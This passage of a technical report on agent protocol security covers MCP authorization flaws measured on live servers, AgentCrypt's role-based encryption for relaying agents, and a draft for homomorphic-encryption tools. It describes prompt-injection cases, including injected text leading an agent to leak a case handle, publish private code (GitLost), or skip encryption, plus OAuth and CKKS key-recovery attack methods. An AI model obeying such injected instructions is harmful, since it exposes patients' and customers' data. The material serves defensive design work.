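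Agents may need DPoP's protection more than people do. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that agents' tokens tend to last longer and pass through more intermediaries, but also notes that DPoP doesn't limit which actions a token allows. If a prompt injection causes the agent to make a harmful call, the client will sign that call like any other.

The July 2026 revision of MCP omits DPoP. It requires clients to send the token as a bearer token, and its authorization rules don't define how to send or check a DPoP proof. MCP permits optional extensions, so DPoP could be added as one, but the project hasn't finished the specification for it. The Model Context Protocol roadmap lists finishing it as a priority for a working group that is still forming. The next release has moved from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, and the roadmap contains no commitment to include DPoP in it.

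MCP's choice is roughly the reverse of what Fett and colleagues favour. They consider audience restrictions too cumbersome for many deployments and tying the token to its sender more robust. An audience restriction limits where a token works, so it combines well with tying the token to its sender, which limits who can use it.

### What researchers found on deployed servers

Many MCP servers don't use OAuth. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent an MCP greeting to 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines and found 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools, 29% relied on fixed tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they examined more closely were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000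 customer records.

By these figures, about 70% of servers had no OAuth, well below the 91.8% that Padilla reported. Much of the difference may come from the samples. Padilla collected addresses from eleven sources and tested servers that completed an MCP greeting, but left out those that answered with an authentication error, which excluded many protected servers. Far fewer servers were completely open. In the one scan where Padilla checked whether tool calls required a credential, 106 of 464 servers (23%) required none.

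Padilla's tests also flagged 18 of the 414 servers for exposing tokens or similar secrets, for example in error messages. Some servers had fixed tokens that were empty or easy to guess. These counts come from one researcher's automated tests, and the set of servers changes quickly. Three days later, 193 of the 464 servers were gone.

OAuth doesn't guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers with a mixture of recorded traffic, altered requests and manual checks, and found at least one flaw in every one. The most common were:

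- 114 servers let anyone register a client with any return address
- 81 accepted requests without PKCE, or with a weak form of it
- 72 didn't show the user where the authorization code would go.

To exploit the first flaw, an attacker registers a client whose return address is on the attacker's own site, then sends the doctor a link to the genuine login page. If the doctor approves, the authorization code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the procedure and knows $v$. DPoP wouldn't help either, because the attacker would tie the new token to their own key.

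The 119 servers aren't a random sample. The tests required servers that register clients automatically. Fewer than half of the 2,428 OAuth servers advertised this feature, and many of those were duplicates or closed to outsiders. The rates may be quite different among servers that register each client by hand. Zhou and colleagues' nine types of flaw also don't include a missing audience check, so we can't tell from their study how many servers would accept a token meant for another server.

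An earlier study, *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), examined source code instead of live servers. The researchers built a program that searches code in several languages for eight kinds of cryptographic mistake, and ran it on 9,403 MCP servers. Of these, 720 contained cryptographic code, and 142 of those misused it, which is 19.7% of the servers with such code and 1.5% of all the servers. Checking by hand, the researchers confirmed all 142 cases but also found mistakes in 5 of 100 servers that the program had cleared, so the true rate is probably a little higher.

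The most common mistake was to encrypt data without any means of detecting changes to it. Others concerned credentials directly. Two servers had working API keys for language models written into their code. Another, for a server-management product called 1Panel, proved its identity with a hash of the API key and the time:

$$\text{token} = \mathrm{MD5}(\text{"1panel"} \,\|\, \text{API key} \,\|\, \text{time})$$

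The sign $\|$ means that the program joins the pieces of text. MD5 is an old hash function that is very fast to compute, so someone who captures a token can test a huge number of possible API keys against it. They could easily find the right key this way unless it is long and random.

Yan and colleagues found that 60 of the 245 servers with cryptographic code in the Smithery registry, a directory of MCP servers, misused cryptography. That is about 24.5%, the same rate as in the larger directory Mcpmarket. In the study's summary, they report "42% insecure servers" for Smithery, but 42% is Smithery's share of all the misuse cases.

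### Who has to secure the new version

The July revision also changed how servers keep track of earlier calls, and this change has drawn the most criticism. Previously, a server could open a session and give the client a session identifier, which the client's software sent back in a header. The revision removed these sessions, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. A tool that needs to keep information between calls now returns a *handle*, such as `case_id: "c-9127"`, and the agent includes it as an ordinary parameter in the next call.

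The security company Akamai argues that this and other additions leave developers to build critical security boundaries themselves. SiliconANGLE's *New MCP specification kills old risks but opens fresh attack surfaces* (2026) reports that Akamai published its analysis on 25 June, a month before the final release. Akamai also says the revision removes older dangers, including the theft of session identifiers. Its research director, Maxim Zavodchik, made the same criticism to SecurityWeek, which adds that the protocol itself isn't becoming more vulnerable. The larger risk is in the servers people build on it.

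Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, goes further and treats a handle as a credential. This is partly right, because a handle is in the model's context, where a prompt injection can reach it. Suppose an injected instruction makes the clinic's agent send `c-9127` to an attacker who has their own account with the classifier. If the classifier looks up cases by handle alone, the attacker can open the patient's case. If it also checks that the case belongs to the account in the token, the attacker can't. So Kale's warning applies only to servers that leave out this check.

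The maintainers removed sessions mainly for scale. Without sessions, any copy of a server can answer any request, and companies can now run MCP servers on the same infrastructure as their other web services, according to a Model Context Protocol post from August. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) adds that the new authorization rules fit the identity systems that large companies already use. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that hosts MCP, accepts that handles put "more responsibility on tool authors" and advises them to limit, check and expire each handle.

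The same revision left less to developers' discretion. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, describes the requirements as lessons from earlier failures, including confusion over tokens' intended audiences. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, lists six refinements to authorization, all established OAuth practice.

An MCP client may use several authorization servers. If a dishonest company runs one of them, it may trick the client into sending it an authorization code that an honest server issued. To prevent this, the client must now record which authorization server it is using before it opens the browser, and reject any reply that names a different one. Authorization servers don't yet have to include their name in their replies, so the check doesn't always happen.

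The revision also discourages the automatic registration that Zhou and colleagues found easy to abuse. The replacement identifies each client by the web address of its published description, and the authorization server must show the user which site will receive the authorization code. An attacker can still publish a description, but the user is more likely to notice an unfamiliar site. The old method will remain available for at least a year.

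It is too early to tell whether the new version is safer in practice, because Zhou and colleagues published in May and Padilla last scanned four days before the release. But their results suggest that many developers won't add protection unless they have to.

A hosting platform can require an access token for every server it hosts. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found no open servers among those that Smithery hosts, compared with 35% of servers hosted elsewhere. The sample was small, with detailed results for only seven open servers, but a plausible explanation is that Smithery puts a gateway that requires an OAuth token in front of every server it hosts. Like other gateways that check requests, it can also read the parameters.

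## AgentCrypt: encrypting data so that relaying agents cannot read it

A gateway that checks access tokens has to read the token but often doesn't need the parameters. The same is true of agents that only pass a request along. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025; revised May 2026) describes a system from J.P. Morgan AI Research. Its main example is a bank's loan agent that needs an applicant's credit score. The request goes through a credit gateway, a network of credit bureaus and one bureau's own agent before it reaches the agent that manages the database, and the score comes back the same way. Without this system, the three agents in the middle decrypt the message to handle it, so they all see a score that only the loan agent needs.

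Agents that relay data may also keep it. If the database agent mixes up two applicants with similar names, the wrong person's record can end up in the memory or logs of all five agents. Ordinary access checks don't prevent this, because they apply when an agent fetches the data and don't control what other agents do with it afterwards.

### What a gateway can read in the headers

The headers that MCP gateways use to route calls can contain task data. In the clinic's call, the `Mcp-Name` header contains `classify_lesion`, which reveals that someone is having a mole checked. When a client asks to read a file instead of calling a tool, the Model Context Protocol requires the same header to contain the file's address. An address like `file:///patients/48213/biopsy.pdf` would reveal the patient number and the procedure.

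Headers also contain any parameters that the tool's developer has marked for copying with `x-mcp-header`. The examples in Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Header Standardization for Streamable HTTP Transport* (2026) are a cloud region, a customer's identifier and a priority level. The Agentic AI Foundation calls these custom headers "the underrated part" of the change. If the classifier's developer marked the patient number, every call would include a line like this:

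```http
Mcp-Param-PatientNumber: 48213
```

The clinic can't leave out the header line, because a server must reject a call if a marked parameter is in the body but missing from the headers, or if the two values differ. This rule stops an attacker from sending one value to the gateway and another to the tool. Developers can mark only text, whole numbers and true-or-false values. The photograph becomes text when encoded in Base64, but it would usually be too long for a header, since some web servers accept only about 8 kilobytes of headers.

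If the clinic encrypted the patient number before its client built the request, the gateway couldn't read the number in either the header or the body, because the two have to match. The gateway could no longer route by that value, but it could still read the name of the tool.

### Encrypting data for a role

To get data past a relay unread, the sender has to encrypt it with a key that belongs to the final reader. With ordinary public-key encryption, the sender must first obtain the reader's public key and check that it is genuine. AgentCrypt uses *identity-based encryption* instead, in which any piece of text can serve as a public key, including an email address or a role such as `manager-of-aaron`. It has four operations:

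1. **Setup.** A key issuer creates a master public key $mpk$, which it publishes, and a master secret key $msk$, which it keeps.
2. **Extract.** The issuer uses $msk$ to compute the private key $sk_{ID}$ for an identity $ID$, and gives it to whoever is entitled to it.
3. **Encrypt.** Anyone who has $mpk$ can encrypt a message $m$ for the identity $ID$.
4. **Decrypt.** Whoever has $sk_{ID}$ can recover the message.

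Together they satisfy

$$\mathrm{Decrypt}\big(sk_{ID},\ \mathrm{Encrypt}(mpk, ID, m)\big) = m$$

except with negligible probability. The sender needs only $mpk$ and the name of the role, and can encrypt a message before anyone in that role has collected a private key. In the loan example, the database's software could encrypt the score for the role `loan-decision`. The agents in the middle would then relay data they can't read.

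### A wrapper that the model cannot switch off

In AgentCrypt, ordinary software does the encrypting because Karthikeyan and colleagues don't want privacy to depend on the model's judgment. They cite an earlier benchmark on which GPT-4, now an old model, leaked private information in more than a quarter of cases. They also point out that an agent with private data and a way to send messages can leak the data by mistake, without an attacker.

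Each cell of the database has a label that specifies who may read it. In one test database, everyone could see an employee's name and job title, only the employee could see their attendance, and the employee and the managers above them could see their pay. When a user asks a question, the user's agent passes it to a database agent, whose model chooses the cells to fetch. The fetching tool reads each cell, encrypts it for the role on its label and returns only the encrypted value, even if the model chose the wrong cell.

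Suppose an HR agent asks an assistant agent to send Aron's salary to his manager, Alice, and the request gets confused with one about Aaron. The tool encrypts Aaron's salary for Aaron's manager, so Alice receives it but can't decrypt it.

That is enough for lookups, which Karthikeyan and colleagues call Level 2. (At Level 1, agents exchange plain text.) At Level 3, the agent can also compute an answer from private data. A *wrapper*, a fixed program around the agent, tracks the labelled data that goes in and encrypts the result.

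### Who may read a computed result

The wrapper needs a rule for labelling a result that comes from several cells. By default, only people who may read every input may read the result. If $R(x)$ is the set of people allowed to read $x$, then a result $y$ computed from $x_1, \dots, x_n$ has

$$R(y) = R(x_1) \cap R(x_2) \cap \dots \cap R(x_n)$$

A trick question shows why the rule is so strict. Alice is allowed to see her own salary and that of Bob, who reports to her, but not Charlie's. She asks the agent to return her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and Bob's salary otherwise. She is allowed to see either number, so a system that checked only the number it returned would allow the answer. But if she gets her own salary back, she learns that Charlie earns more than 100,000.

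Under AgentCrypt's rule, the result depends on all three salaries, so Alice can't decrypt it. The label has to include all three no matter which number the agent returns. If it listed only Charlie and the person whose salary the agent returned, Alice might be able to work out the answer from the label.

To apply the rule, the wrapper joins the labels into one identity, such as `PolicyA_AND_PolicyB`, and encrypts the result for that identity. The issuer should give the matching private key only to someone who satisfies both policies.

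The rule is too strict for ordinary statistics, since a department's average salary depends on everyone's pay and hardly anyone could read it. AgentCrypt therefore allows approved tools that compute one particular function and attach their own label to the result, such as a tool that releases industry averages to authorised analysts. Whoever approves such a tool has to consider what its results reveal, because in a department of two, either person can work out the other's salary from the average. Karthikeyan and colleagues suggest combining AgentCrypt with differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise to results, but leave that for future work.

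### What the tests found

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write test scenarios based on American and European privacy laws and to generate accompanying artificial databases, then checked both by hand. They report that the agents reasoned correctly in at least 84% of the 914 scenarios and that AgentCrypt preserved privacy in all of them.

The total consists of 338 attack scenarios and four groups of 144, one for each kind of mistake an agent can make without an attacker. The table gives the error rates for these four groups.

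| Mistake | Rate | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Wrong database | 5.5% | Confusing two financial databases with similar titles |
| Wrong part of the database | 1.4% | Using one person's row when the question was about the whole column |
| Wrong tool | 4.0% | Computing a sum when the user asked for a median |
| Runtime error | 3.5% | Agents time out or exceed the limit on messages |

The four groups are probably the same 144 scenarios, counted once for each kind of mistake. An earlier version of the paper measured all four kinds on a single benchmark and reported correct decisions in at least 85% of scenarios. Subtracting the four error rates from 100% leaves 85.6%, which makes sense as an overall success rate only if all four rates come from the same scenarios. If they do, there are 482 different scenarios instead of 914, and the 84% average gives the 144 four times their proper weight.

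A run can fail its task and still count as private. The task succeeds if the user gets the right answer, while privacy requires only that nobody can decrypt data that the labels forbid them to read. For example, if Alice receives Aaron's encrypted salary and cannot decrypt it, the task has failed but the salary is still secret. An agent that times out also fails the task without breaking privacy.

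The wrong-tool errors are harder to classify. A user who asks for a median and gets a sum has learned something they didn't ask for. Karthikeyan and colleagues acknowledge that this could look like a leak, but they count it as private because the policy allowed the user to have the sum.

The perfect privacy score is expected if the software encrypts every output according to its label, because then no mistake by the model can expose a protected value. The tests are a useful check that the software does this, but they provide much less evidence about what would happen if someone attacked the wrapper or stole a key.

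One of the attacks resembles GitLost, in which a planted message led an agent to publish private code. According to AgentCrypt's designers, its policy software should block the request, and if it doesn't, the agent could publish only encrypted text. That works when the agent only relays data. But a coding agent usually has to read the code, and once it has the code in plain text, the only remaining protection is the wrapper's control over what the agent sends out.

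### What the guarantee depends on

AgentCrypt depends on correct labels. Karthikeyan and colleagues removed labels from some cells in ten databases and sent 120 queries about those cells. The wrapper stopped every query before returning any data. But it can't detect an incorrect label. If someone labels a salary as visible to all employees, AgentCrypt will encrypt it so that all employees can decrypt it.

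The wrapper also has to be free of serious bugs, and every message from the agent has to go through it. This matters most at Level 3, where the computing agent normally sees the data in plain text. If the agent could bypass the wrapper to write to an ordinary log or open a web page, it could leak whatever it had read. The security analysis assumes an attacker who controls everything the model writes, but not one who takes over the whole database agent. Karthikeyan and colleagues concede that they can't protect against the second, because the database agent has access to the full database.

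Even with a perfect wrapper, the model provider may see the data. If a bank ran Level 3 on a rented model and put customers' records in the model's context, the relays could not read the credit scores, but the provider could. The tests also used a rented model, GPT-4o, though with artificial records.

Decryption can also happen too early on the user's side. In the tests, the user's agent received the user's private key, decrypted the answer and used it to write a reply, so the answer was in plain text in that agent's context. The private key is a credential too, so it needs the same protection as an API key or an access token.

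Users must also trust the key issuer, because anyone who has the master secret key can compute every private key and read everything. A bank may be happy to run the issuer itself for its own staff, but a clinic and an outside classifier would have to agree on an issuer they both trust, or split the master key among several servers so that no single server can create private keys.

AgentCrypt mainly protects the data that comes back from a database. The question travels between the agents in readable form, so an agent that relays "What is Aaron's salary?" learns whom the user is asking about. The clinic could use identity-based encryption for its parameters by encrypting the photograph for the identity `skin-tool.example`. The gateway then couldn't read the photograph, so it couldn't check it against the clinic's rules, and that check may be the reason the clinic has a gateway. The classifier's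 operator and cloud host could still read the photograph.

### The cost of keeping data encrypted during the computation

AgentCrypt can use homomorphic encryption for data that even the computing agent shouldn't read. The model then chooses only the database, the rows and columns, and the operation. A tool computes the encrypted result and converts it from the database's key to the user's key without decrypting it. If the request is for one person's record, the tool converts the result to that person's key, no matter who made the request.

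AgentCrypt still leaves the column names and the identifier column unencrypted so that the model can find the right rows. A model working with an encrypted medical database could therefore see which patient numbers are in it, but not the patients' test results.

The researchers timed the encrypted operations on a rented Amazon server with four virtual processors and 32 gigabytes of memory. They used CKKS, a form of homomorphic encryption for approximate arithmetic on many numbers at once. When they summed a column, encryption and decryption times hardly changed with the number of rows, but the addition took longer with more rows. Adding 3,000 unencrypted numbers takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

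Sorting is far slower, taking about 150 seconds for 50 encrypted numbers. CKKS handles addition and multiplication well, but comparing two encrypted numbers takes a long series of these operations, and the number of comparisons in the researchers' chosen sorting method grows with the square of the list's length. Finding a median or a percentile also requires comparisons. The researchers also tried TFHE, a form of homomorphic encryption that is faster at individual yes-or-no operations, but it took about ten times as long as CKKS to sort 64 numbers.

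## A draft standard for tools that compute on encrypted inputs

AgentCrypt was slow at sorting because homomorphic encryption (HE) handles comparisons badly. Image classifiers suit HE better because they mostly multiply pixels by fixed weights and add up the results. In a June 2026 IETF draft, Lun Li of Huawei and Yaowei Tu of the National University of Singapore proposed extending MCP to support tools that compute on encrypted inputs. With this extension, the clinic's classifier could work on an encrypted photograph.

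The draft is a proposal that the IETF has not endorsed. According to minutes published by the IETF (2026), participants at a July meeting decided to split it in two. A privacy research group plans to adopt an analysis of the encryption once Li and Tu resubmit it, and the protocol part will go to the foundation behind MCP. In late August, the IETF record still listed only the first version, which expires on 31 December.

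### Adding two encrypted numbers

HE hides a number behind a large mask, which only the key holder can remove, and a small random error called *noise*. A toy version shows how the two behave. All its arithmetic is modulo 1024, so values wrap round to 0 after 1023. The clinic chooses a secret key, here $s = 13$. To encrypt a message $m$, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, its software picks a random number $a$ and a small noise value $e$, and computes

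$$b = a s + 256m + e \pmod{1024}$$

The ciphertext is the pair $(a, b)$. The factor 256 spaces the messages far enough apart that a little noise can't turn one into another.

| | Message $m$ | Noise $e$ | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First ciphertext | 1 | 3 | 700 | 143 |
| Second ciphertext | 2 | −5 | 451 | 226 |
| Their sum | 3 | −2 | 127 | 369 |

The server gets the last row by adding the $a$ values and the $b$ values, and it doesn't need the key for that. The clinic then removes the mask:

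$$369 - 127 \times 13 \equiv 766 \pmod{1024}$$

Dividing 766 by 256 gives 2.99, which rounds to 3, the correct sum.

The noise values add up too, which is why the clinic gets 766 instead of 768. Decryption works as long as the total noise stays below 128 in either direction. If the noise reached 128, the clinic would get $768 + 128 = 896$, halfway between 768, which stands for 3, and 1024, which wraps round to 0. Rounding up would then give 0 instead of 3. If the server added 43 ciphertexts with noise 3 each, the total noise would be 129 and the result would be wrong.

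Without the noise, someone who knew the message in one ciphertext could usually work out $s$ with simple algebra. An attacker could also try all 1,024 possible keys in the toy version, but a real key consists of thousands of numbers. Recovering such a key from noisy equations is called the *learning with errors* problem, and these schemes are secure only if it is hard to solve.

### Multiplication and depth

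Multiplication is harder because it multiplies the scale and the noise as well. With the same two messages, the hidden values multiply to

$$(256 \times 1 + 3)(256 \times 2 - 5) = 131{,}313 = 65{,}536 \times 2 + 241$$

The product contains the right answer, 2, but the scale has grown from 256 to 65,536 and the noise to 241. A modulus of 1024 is too small to hold these values, so real schemes use much larger ones.

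Dividing by 256 gives about 513, which is $256 \times 2$ with noise of about 1. The server can do this division, called *rescaling*, on the ciphertext, but the modulus shrinks by the same factor. The noise is unusually small because the two errors nearly cancel. If the second error had been 5 instead of −5, the noise would have been about 11.

Multiplying two ciphertexts also multiplies their masks, so the result depends on $s^2$ as well as $s$. The clinic therefore gives the server an *evaluation key*, which the server can use to convert the result back to the usual form but not to decrypt it.

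Each rescaling uses up part of the modulus, so the clinic must choose a modulus large enough for the longest chain of multiplications in the computation. The length of that chain is the computation's *depth*. Squaring a number three times in a row gives $x^8$ and has depth 3, while squaring a thousand numbers once each has depth 1. If each rescaling removes 40 bits, a 438-bit modulus allows at most ten in a row, and fewer in practice because some bits must be left to hold the answer.

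A larger modulus weakens the encryption unless the key grows with it, so deep computations need larger ciphertexts. The alternative is *bootstrapping*, which refreshes a ciphertext so that the server can continue, but it is very slow.

### CKKS: approximate answers and thousands of numbers at once

Li and Tu allow for several HE schemes, but their examples use CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic that Cheon, Kim and colleagues presented in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*. An exact scheme would round 766 to the message 3. CKKS returns $766/256 = 2.992$ without rounding, so the noise stays in the result and counts as one more small measurement error.

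CKKS makes deeper computations practical. Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, explain that its errors grow much more slowly because it avoids the large scaling factor that exact schemes need to keep the noise removable. A classifier can usually tolerate the loss of accuracy, because a score of 2.992 leads to the same diagnosis as 3.

CKKS also *packs* many numbers into one ciphertext. It replaces the single numbers $a$, $b$ and $s$ with polynomials that have $N$ coefficients each, where $N$ is called the degree. One ciphertext then has $N/2$ *slots*, each holding a separate number, and a single addition or multiplication acts on all of them.

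The server can't directly combine numbers in different slots, so it has to rotate the list to line them up. Classifiers need this constantly. For example, a common operation in image recognition replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its eight neighbours. The server can compute this for all pixels at once by making eight rotated copies of the image, multiplying each copy and the original by a weight, and adding the results. Rotations require additional evaluation keys, called *Galois keys*.

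### The photograph's route in six steps

Li and Tu split the software into a trusted local part and an untrusted remote part. On the clinic's side, the agent works with a small MCP server that does all the encryption and decryption. A remote MCP server runs the classifier.

| Key | What it does | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key | Decrypts results | Only the clinic's local encryption server |
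| Public key | Encrypts images | The local server, which may share it |
| Evaluation key | Allows multiplication and rotation of encrypted data | The local server, with a copy at the classifier |

Before the first call, the clinic sends the evaluation key to the classifier, which stores it under the clinic's identifier. Each photograph then goes through these steps:

1. The agent asks the local server to encrypt the photograph. It passes the file's location, so the pixels don't appear in the request.
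2. The local server encrypts the pixels and responds to the agent.
3. The agent uploads the encrypted data to the classifier in pieces and then calls the classification tool.
4. The classifier computes on the ciphertexts with the stored evaluation key and returns an encrypted score.
5. The agent saves the encrypted score to a file and asks the local server to decrypt it.
6. The local server decrypts the score with the secret key and returns it to the agent.

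In steps 3 and 4, a gateway between the clinic and the classifier and the classifier's cloud host would both handle only ciphertext. This protects the image much better than TLS, which would leave it decrypted on each of those machines.

If the clinic rents its model, then to hide the photograph from the model provider, the doctor would also have to leave it on the clinic's own disk and give the model only the file's location. The provider would still see the score after step 6.

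Prompt injection could also still cause the agent to skip the encryption and send the file to another tool. Li and Tu exclude compromised clients from their threat model, so the clinic would need other controls on what the agent may do with the file.

### How big an encrypted photograph is

A CKKS ciphertext normally consists of two polynomials. With a degree of 16,384 and a 438-bit modulus, a common upper limit for this degree at the usual security level, its size is

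$$2 \times 16{,}384 \times 438 \text{ bits} = 14{,}352{,}384 \text{ bits} \approx 1.8 \text{ MB}$$

Each ciphertext has 8,192 slots, and each number takes up about 219 bytes, compared with one byte for an ordinary pixel value. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so it would need 19 ciphertexts, or about 34 MB, if the software filled every slot.

In practice the encrypted image can be much larger. Li and Tu demonstrated a prototype in July that decides whether a picture shows a cat. Their slides for the IETF's *Hackathon* give these figures for one run:

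| Item | Prototype |
|---|---:|
| Picture | 32 × 32 pixels, in colour |
| Encrypted picture | about 192 MB |
| Encrypted answer | about 1 MB |
| Evaluation keys | about 1.8 GB |
| Computation on the server, with nine processor threads | 77.8 seconds |
| Whole process | 90.1 seconds |

The picture has only 3,072 values, which would fit into one ciphertext with 8,192 slots, but the encrypted version was about a hundred times larger than that ciphertext. The prototype may spread the picture over many ciphertexts to make the server's computation easier, since the names of the uploaded files in the draft seem to refer to separate colour channels and phases.

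MCP has no way to send raw binary data, so the client must encode the ciphertexts as Base64 text, which adds a third to their size. Li and Tu suggest splitting the ciphertexts into pieces of up to 32 MiB (about 33.6 million bytes) before encoding. Each full piece becomes about 45 MB of text, and the prototype's cat picture needs at least six pieces. The evaluation keys would need more than 50 pieces if uploaded the same way, but the classifier can store them for later calls.

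The draft's sample response contains a computation time of 57.1 seconds. The sample is there to show developers what the fields look like, and Li and Tu don't present it as a benchmark. The prototype's time of 77.8 seconds was actually measured, but on only one small picture. The prototype gave a 65.7% probability that the picture showed a cat, which is little evidence of its accuracy in general.

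The slides at least include the overhead of encryption and upload. Machado and Idalino, who tested encrypted pneumonia detection on small medical images in *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning with Homomorphic Encryption*, say that HE benchmarks often leave such overhead out. The clinic may accept a wait of a minute and a half for one mole, but that wait would be a serious obstacle for an agent that makes dozens of calls in a row. A useful skin classifier would probably also need a larger image and a deeper network than the prototype's.

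### What the classifier's developer has to change

The developer can train the classifier on ordinary images and doesn't need to encrypt its weights. But neural networks also contain steps that HE can't perform directly. One of the most common is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

This requires a comparison, so developers replace ReLU with a polynomial, which needs only addition and multiplication. A simple one that fits well between −1 and 1 is

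$$p(x) = 0.094 + 0.5x + 0.469x^2$$

| $x$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | $p(x)$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −10 | 0 | 42.0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 10 | 52.0 |

The polynomial is a tolerable substitute within its range, but the errors quickly become very large outside it. The developer has to scale the weights so the values inside the network stay in range, and often has to retrain the network with the polynomial in place. An unusual photograph could still push a value out of range, and the server couldn't detect this because it can't read the value.

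A higher-degree polynomial could approximate ReLU more closely, but it would increase the depth of the computation and therefore the size of the ciphertexts. Some systems avoid the approximation by having the client help with each comparison, but this requires many more messages between client and server. Either way, the converted classifier differs slightly from the original, so a medical classifier would need its accuracy tested again.

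The last step now happens at the clinic, where the client converts the server's *logit*, a raw score that can be any number, into a probability. The prototype's 65.7%, for example, corresponds to a logit of about 0.65.

### Why the access token stays readable

Homomorphic encryption (HE) protects the image because the classifier can process it and return an answer without decrypting it. A credential, however, is useful only if the service can read the result of the validity check, because an ordinary service needs that result to decide whether to do the work.

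If the clinic encrypted its token with the same key as the photograph, the classifier could compare the encrypted token with the valid one, but the result would be encrypted too. Only the clinic could read that result, so the classifier would have to ask the clinic whether the clinic's own token was valid. If the clinic encrypted the token with the classifier's key instead, the classifier could decrypt it, which is roughly what TLS already allows.

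Some services could be built to accept the encrypted token without decrypting it. Anyone who copied the ciphertext could then send it again, so the ciphertext would itself be a bearer token. A signature made with a private key is a far better way to authenticate and takes very little computation to check.

Li and Tu send a readable bearer token with every upload and every request. Adapted to the clinic, the main part of the request in step 3 looks like this:

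```json
{
  "name": "classify_encrypted_lesion",
  "arguments": {
    "auth_token": "example-token",
    "session_id": "mole-photo-0031",
    "client_id": "clinic-117"
  }
}
```

The client has already uploaded the image under the `session_id`, so this message doesn't include it. The server checks the token against a stored hash, which protects the token if someone steals the server's database. However, the server and any gateway that terminates TLS still receive the token itself.

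Li and Tu put the token among the tool's arguments, which the model normally writes, instead of in MCP's usual HTTP header. Unless the client adds it separately, the token has to be in the model's context.

A thief with the token couldn't decrypt the photograph, but could run computations at the clinic's expense and perhaps replace an uploaded piece so that the clinic received an answer about the wrong image. The classifier's company learns who is calling, when, how much data they send and which tool they request.

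### Encryption doesn't prove that the answer is right

A server that can't read the photograph can still return a wrong answer. It could save money by running a smaller network, or skip the computation and make up a score. If it has the clinic's public key, it can encrypt "benign" and send that back, and the clinic would decrypt it without any error.

The server can also change a message without knowing its contents. In the toy version, the ciphertext $(700, 143)$ contains the message 1. Adding 256 to its second number gives $(700, 399)$, which decrypts to 2. Useful computation relies on the same property, so a scheme that lets the server add numbers can't treat every change as tampering.

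Li and Tu require integrity protection for messages between the clinic and the server, and recommend signatures or message authentication codes (short tags that reveal changes) in addition to TLS. These prevent an outsider from altering a message in transit undetected, but they don't show what the server did before it signed its answer.

Li and Tu's threat model covers an honest-but-curious server and an attacker who has long-term read-only access to it. But in their security section, they assert that users' data stays secure even after a "total server perimeter breach". That doesn't follow, because an intruder who has taken over the server can alter its answers as well as read its files.

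Altered answers can eventually expose the secret key. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (Bian, Choe and colleagues, 2026) studies clients that check whether a decrypted result looks plausible and ask again if it doesn't. A malicious server can send manipulated results and watch for a retry. Each reaction reveals at most one bit of information. With a degree of 16,384 and an ordinary key, the attack recovered the whole key in every trial after about 27,300 reactions.

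The attack needs certain evaluation keys, which many CKKS systems give to the server, and a victim that keeps retrying. A doctor would give up long before the thousandth retry, but an agent that retries automatically might not. Limiting retries and alerting a person after a few implausible results would make the attack much harder. Switching to an exact scheme wouldn't remove the danger, since researchers had already found similar attacks on exact schemes.

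### How a decrypted result can reveal the key

CKKS has another weakness even when the server follows the protocol. Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that someone who has a ciphertext and sees its decrypted result may be able to compute the secret key.

The toy version shows why. Suppose the clinic uses CKKS-style decryption and publishes the result 2.992. The server multiplies by 256 to get 766. It already has the ciphertext $(127, 369)$, and it knows how decryption works, so it can write

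$$127 s \equiv 369 - 766 \equiv 627 \pmod{1024}$$

Only $s = 13$ satisfies this equation, so the server has the key. An exact scheme would have published 3, which would leave the noise unknown, and any of 256 values could replace 766 in the equation. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* explains that an attacker who knows the inputs and the computation could work out an exact result themselves, so seeing it decrypted tells them nothing new. A CKKS result also includes the noise.

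Li and Micciancio tested the attack on five open-source implementations of CKKS, using computations such as means, variances and the logistic function. All were vulnerable, and recovering a key took a few seconds. The libraries had implemented CKKS correctly, but the standard definition of security that CKKS satisfies doesn't cover an attacker who sees decrypted results.

In one example, hospitals upload encrypted records to a shared cloud service. An investigator asks for a statistic and receives the decrypted answer. The answer may look harmless, but it could be enough to reveal the key and expose every patient's record.

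In *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice*, Cheon, Hong and Kim (2020) responded to an early version of the paper by examining which applications the attack affects. They also extended their own library in response. The attack doesn't apply if the clinic keeps the classifier's score to itself. Agents make that condition harder to meet because much of their work is passing results from one tool to the next. The clinic's agent might send the score to a reporting tool run by the same company as the classifier, which would give that company both the ciphertext and its decryption.

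How much the company could learn depends on what the agent sends. A single score reveals far less than a full list of 8,192 decrypted numbers, and a rounded percentage reveals even less. Tools that return long lists, such as one that marks the suspicious parts of an image, pose a greater risk. If the key leaked, the classifier's company could decrypt every clinic photograph it had kept that was encrypted under that key. The draft encourages clients to reuse keys for a long time, since replacing them may mean uploading another 1.8 GB.

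### Adding noise before sharing a result

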